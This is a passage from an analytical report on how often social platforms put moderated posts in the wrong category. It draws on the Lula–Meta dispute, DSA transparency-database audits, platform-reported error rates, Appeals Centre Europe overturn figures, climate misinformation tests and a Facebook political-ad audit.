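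A complete list of measures against Lula's official accounts would be much better evidence. The court asked for one in its first order, covering every measure since 16 August, with the time, the reason and whether a person or software had acted (La República's *Brasil pide explicaciones a Meta por denuncias de la campaña de Lula* (2026)). It would point towards bias if an employee had started the block by hand, or if someone had changed a threshold shortly before it. It would also help to know how many accounts the same fraud sweep disabled by mistake, and whose they were. If Lula's was one of several hundred, mostly belonging to shops and charities, error would be the obvious explanation. Meta never told the court whether other automated restrictions had affected the campaigns during the runoff.

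The most direct test would be to change only the political affiliation. Meta could run the rejected advertisement through the same filter with Bolsonaro's name in place of Lula's, or replay the No Kings traffic from a pro-Trump group's account. Users found the gap in the chatbot's filters in a similar way, by giving it matching requests for the two candidates.

Figures on reach, which both sides preferred, are much less useful. The Workers' Party calculated that Bolsonaro's page drew 2.96 times as much engagement as Lula's with 17.2 percent fewer followers (JC's *Campanha de Lula acusa Meta de tentativa de interferência nas eleições* (2026)). Meta answered that Lula's Instagram accounts had reached about 1.5 times as many people as Bolsonaro's. Both can be true, since a smaller audience can be more enthusiastic, and neither figure shows how many people would have seen the posts if they had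 been treated differently.

Outsiders can't directly test Meta's fraud or security systems without the company's help. By 18 October, the Brazilian government had asked the country's data-protection agency and federal prosecutors to look into Meta, with the aim of auditing its automated systems (Marques, 2026, *Governo acionou ANPD e MPF para apurar se Meta violou leis digitais*). Such an audit could cover what the electoral court could not examine, though the request came from a government led by one of the two candidates.

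## How often categories are wrong: the evidence from large datasets

Most of the disputes described so far became public because a user persisted, a campaign complained or a newspaper took an interest, so they can't show how often platforms put posts in the wrong category. Measuring that would require a random sample of posts, with the platform's category and an independent judgement for each one. Outsiders almost never get all of this for ordinary posts, but several datasets contain part of it.

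The answer also depends on which mistake one counts. A platform gets the category wrong if it applies a rule the post doesn't fall under. It gets the outcome wrong if it removes a post its rules allow or leaves up one they forbid. Most published error rates cover only outcomes. A reviewer who removes a death threat as spam gets only the category wrong. Meta's software got both wrong in 2026 when it classified an advertisement by Lula's campaign as a scam. In the "two buttons" case, Facebook changed the category without telling the user, but the removal was still wrong.

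### The EU's statements of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account. The statement has to identify the restriction, the law or platform term that justifies it, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. Platforms also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The copy leaves out the post and, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out, the information on how to challenge the decision.

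For each statement, the platform must choose one of the 16 categories listed in the European Commission's *API and Schema*. These include "illegal or harmful speech", "cyber violence", "negative effects on civic discourse or elections" and "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Platforms can optionally add further categories and more specific keywords.

The list has no category for health misinformation. If Facebook removed the joke about the health minister giving out free poison with every jab, it could plausibly file the removal under harmful speech, civic discourse, public security or "other violation". Keywords for misinformation and for risks to public health would make the reason clear, but they are optional. The database records only restrictions, so it leaves out posts that stay up under an exception for satire, as well as rule-breaking posts that the platform ignores.

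The Commission changed the list of categories on 1 July 2025. It added "cyber violence", dropped "pornography or sexualized content", and renamed the catch-all "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". It also merged the keywords for misinformation, disinformation and foreign manipulation, and narrowed the hate speech keyword to illegal incitement. That keyword, the most obvious one for hateful posts, therefore no longer covers those that break Meta's rules but no law. Anyone comparing figures from before and after that date has to allow for these changes.

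### What auditors found in the database

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days of the database. On five of the eight, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which covered unrelated things such as nudity, language requirements and banned goods. Only four platforms used keywords. YouTube attached one to about 83 percent of its statements, but it was always "other" because, the company said, its mapping was unfinished.

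X's statements were hard to believe. X reported that every post it restricted was illegal, that 99.8 percent were synthetic media, and that it had acted on all of them without automation on the day they appeared. Its transparency report for a partly overlapping period described about two million actions, most of them automated.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined a sample of 131 million statements that also covered shops and app stores. In 99.8 percent of them, the platform relied on its own terms rather than the law. Whenever Facebook cited its terms, it gave the same ground, a violation of "sections 3.2", whatever the post contained. Users may have received more specific notices, but a researcher using the database can't tell hate speech from bullying by the stated ground.

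The catch-all category is vague rather than wrong. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, observe that any post that breaks a specific rule in a platform's terms also breaks the terms. A platform choosing between "cyber violence" and "other violation" is therefore often choosing between two true descriptions, with no guidance on the form about which to prefer. The keywords also overlap, since those for the catch-all include age restrictions, which the category for protecting minors also covers.

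Ranucci and colleagues conclude that the form's design probably explains some of the vagueness that people blame on the platforms. This argument is persuasive because anyone can check it against the published list. Their other evidence is much weaker. They had a language model match 447 policy documents to the categories, and a human reader agreed with only about 30 percent of its labels in a test sample. They also sometimes treat the 99.8 percent figure as the share of statements in the catch-all category, when it is the share that cite a platform's terms.

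Vague categories make even simple questions hard to answer. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in moderation around the European Parliament elections of June 2024, using 1.58 billion statements from eight months. They found no meaningful change, but could not tell whether the platforms had done nothing or had acted in ways the form didn't show. On 10 May, for example, TikTok suspended many accounts, but its statements were too generic for the researchers to establish whether the suspensions were related to the elections.

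Platforms must also publish transparency reports with totals for each category, but these totals can be incomplete. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, added up the categories in Instagram's first report under the DSA and found that 71.4 million of its 76.3 million removals were missing from them. Many of these were probably spam, which had no row in that report and accounted for 29.6 million removals in the next. By the third report, the number missing had fallen to about 1.25 million out of 12.1 million.

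### The new reporting template

The July 2025 change was part of an attempt to fix this. Platforms now have to use a common template for their transparency reports, with the same categories as the database. The first of these reports came out in early 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), researchers can now check the reports against the database.

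Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did so for the second half of 2025, when the same eight platforms submitted 630 million statements. They found inconsistencies on all eight. The table's two columns, which should match, show how many actions several platforms took on their own initiative for violations of their terms.

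| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Meta's figures agree fairly well, so comparing its categories over time is worthwhile. YouTube's database records cover less than 1 percent of the actions in its own report, and that small share may be unusual, so drawing conclusions from its categories would be unwise. X still labelled almost all its statements as synthetic media two years after the first audit revealed the problem.

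A platform could fill in every field consistently and still choose the wrong category for half its posts. Auditors can't detect these errors without seeing the posts, so these studies are better evidence of vague and unreliable records than of misjudged posts.

### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

Meta, which can see the posts, has published some error rates for removals in general. *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, a January 2025 post by its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, says that Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1 percent of what people posted. It says that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, meaning the item may not have broken the rules. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily.

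Meta later reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, it said that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct, which means that up to one in ten removals on Facebook and one in eight on Instagram were still wrong. These error rates are near the low end of Kaplan's range, so the improvement since his estimate may be smaller than the US figure suggests.

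The new EU reports contain higher scores, but these are for automated moderation. Precision is the share of posts a system acted on that broke a rule, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that it caught. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues list precision of 96 percent for Facebook and 97 percent for Instagram, but recall of only 52 and 73 percent, respectively. On these figures, Facebook's software was usually right when it acted but missed nearly half of the posts it should have caught.

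Facebook also reported 100 percent accuracy, but that measure counts every harmless post that the software rightly left alone. Because nearly all posts are harmless, accuracy can be high even when the software misses most violations. YouTube reported 99 percent accuracy for users' posts but a recall of 0.15 percent, which would mean that it missed more than 99 in 100 violations. The recall figure is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently from the other platforms.

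All these numbers come from the platforms, which choose the sample and decide what counts as correct. By Kaplan's definition, if Meta removed a post for hateful conduct when it only broke the bullying rules, the removal would not be a mistake, because the post broke some rule. Meta doesn't publish how often it chooses the wrong category.

### Dispute bodies outside the platforms

Under the DSA, people in the EU can challenge a platform's decision without going to court by taking it to an independent dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified. One of the busier bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles complaints about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Submitting a dispute is free. The centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own rules, including the exceptions. Platforms have to engage with the process in good faith, but the decisions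 are not binding.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). An earlier report, covering the ten months to August 2025, counted nearly 10,000 disputes, of which just over 3,300 were eligible. By the end of March 2026, staff had reviewed the content in 2,907 of the latest year's disputes and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59 percent).

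The Centre also decided 7,378 disputes in the user's favour by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Most of these concerned suspended accounts. Counting them would raise the overturn rate to 88 percent, but nobody had judged whether the platform was right. Platforms supplied the content behind a suspension in fewer than 150 disputes, and the Centre overturned only 35 percent of those suspensions.

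The figures for three of the categories in this dispute differ a good deal:

| Category | Overturned after the platform removed the post | Overturned after the platform left the post up |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
| Misinformation | 0 of 12 | 96 of 310 (31%) |

Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on online safety and the media brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes over posts left up. They know the rules and presumably picked posts that they thought broke them, so the top right figure does not show that platforms get 70 percent of all hate speech reports wrong. The lower rate for misinformation might mean that platforms judge it better, or that people who report it choose weaker cases.

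#### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 30 of the removals, and the platform reverses 15. It has reversed 50 percent of the appealed removals and 1.5 percent of all removals. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody has checked the other 970 removals.

If all 970 were right, the platform made 15 mistakes in 1,000, or 1.5 percent. If one in ten of them was wrong, it made another 97 mistakes, for a total of 112, or 11.2 percent. The overturn rate is 50 percent either way. If 60 of the removals that stand were justified but made under the wrong rule, none of these percentages would include those errors.

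The real proportions are far more lopsided. The Centre reviewed 341 removals by Facebook in a year, while Facebook submitted about 184 million statements of reasons in six months. The overturn rate is still useful to users deciding whether to appeal, since a case that gets a proper review has a good chance of succeeding.

Platforms often don't act on a successful dispute, though. Meta restored a Czech photographer's nude portrait three months after the photographer submitted the dispute, but of more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' disputes, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

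In another dispute, the Centre changed the category as well as the outcome. An organisation that supports independent media complained that a TikTok video was misinformation. The video showed a newsreader with a fake voice talking about Russian missiles. The Centre decided that it should come down for breaking TikTok's rule on AI-generated content instead. The video was still online in mid-April 2026.

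### Climate videos reported to YouTube and TikTok

Researchers can also test platforms by reporting posts themselves. Science Feedback, a French fact-checking organisation, and its Spanish counterpart Maldita.es did this with 174 TikTok videos and 163 YouTube videos in French and Spanish. In the first round, an AI model picked out likely climate misinformation, and fact-checkers confirmed that the most-viewed videos broke the platforms' rules. They then searched for more such videos from accounts that had posted them before.

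YouTube did not answer any of the reports of climate misinformation described in Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* (October 2026). It has no rule against such videos, only one against running advertisements on them. Fewer than 5 percent of the reported videos showed signs of losing their advertisements within 72 hours. YouTube's reporting page doesn't mention that a video can lose its advertisements, so someone who reports one can't tell whether the report worked.

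TikTok bans climate denial as harmful misinformation. It restricted only a small minority of the videos. In the cases the researchers could trace, it applied its rule on conspiracy theories, which leads to demotion, while other rules lead to removal. A video claiming that governments invented global warming may fit both categories, so TikTok's choice wasn't necessarily wrong, but it kept the videos online. TikTok also took no action against other videos that made almost the same claims as the ones it demoted, and this inconsistency is harder to defend than the choice of rule. The researchers appealed 147 decisions and won none.

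The researchers looked for popular videos and repeat offenders, so the test doesn't measure an average error rate, though popular videos from known offenders ought to be the easiest to catch. Fact-checkers may read a rule more strictly than TikTok does. Maldita also took complaints to an out-of-court body in Spain, which answered about a tenth of them within a month.

### When is an advertisement political?

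The best independent measurement of how often categories are wrong comes from advertisements, because Facebook publishes them in a library that researchers can read. Advertisers who want to run an ad about politics or a social issue on Facebook must prove their identity, declare the ad as political and state who paid for it. If they don't declare it, Facebook is supposed to detect that the ad is political.

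Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, collected 33.8 million ads that ran between July 2020 and February 2021 from about 215,000 pages that had run political ads. Advertisers had declared most of the political ads themselves, so the researchers concentrated on undeclared ads and compared Facebook's decision about each with their own judgement of whether it was political. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a political ad as missed only when it came from a plainly political page, such as a party's.

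Researchers identified roughly 189,000 ads on which Facebook's enforcement could be judged right or wrong. Facebook had correctly caught about 32,000 political ads, wrongly labelled about 40,000 ads as political and missed about 117,000 political ones, so it was wrong on 83 percent of them. In the United States, 55 percent of the ads it labelled as political were not. It missed more elsewhere, and in some countries its miss rate on plainly political pages was up to 53 times the American rate.

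The denominator matters here too. The roughly 157,000 mistakes were less than half a percent of all the ads in the study, and the missed ads were under 3 percent of the political ones. These smaller figures are better for estimating how many political ads ran without a label, though the researchers' cautious definition left out some misses. The 83 percent figure is better for judging the system's purpose, catching advertisers who didn't declare themselves, and it shows that Facebook did this badly. Some advertisers even kept running undeclared political ads in the United States during Facebook's temporary ban on political ads after the 2020 election.

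Meta's software has presumably improved since 2021, so those rates may be out of date. The consequences of a mistake have also changed, because in October 2025 Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social-issue ads in the EU, where it considered the requirements of a new law on political advertising unworkable. Meta now rejects any EU ad it wrongly classifies as political, and the advertiser can no longer fix the problem by adding a disclaimer. A political ad that Meta misses runs despite the ban, without a notice of who paid for it. Meta counts health as a social issue, so a charity can advertise a vaccination campaign in the EU only if Meta decides that the ad is ordinary health information and not politics.
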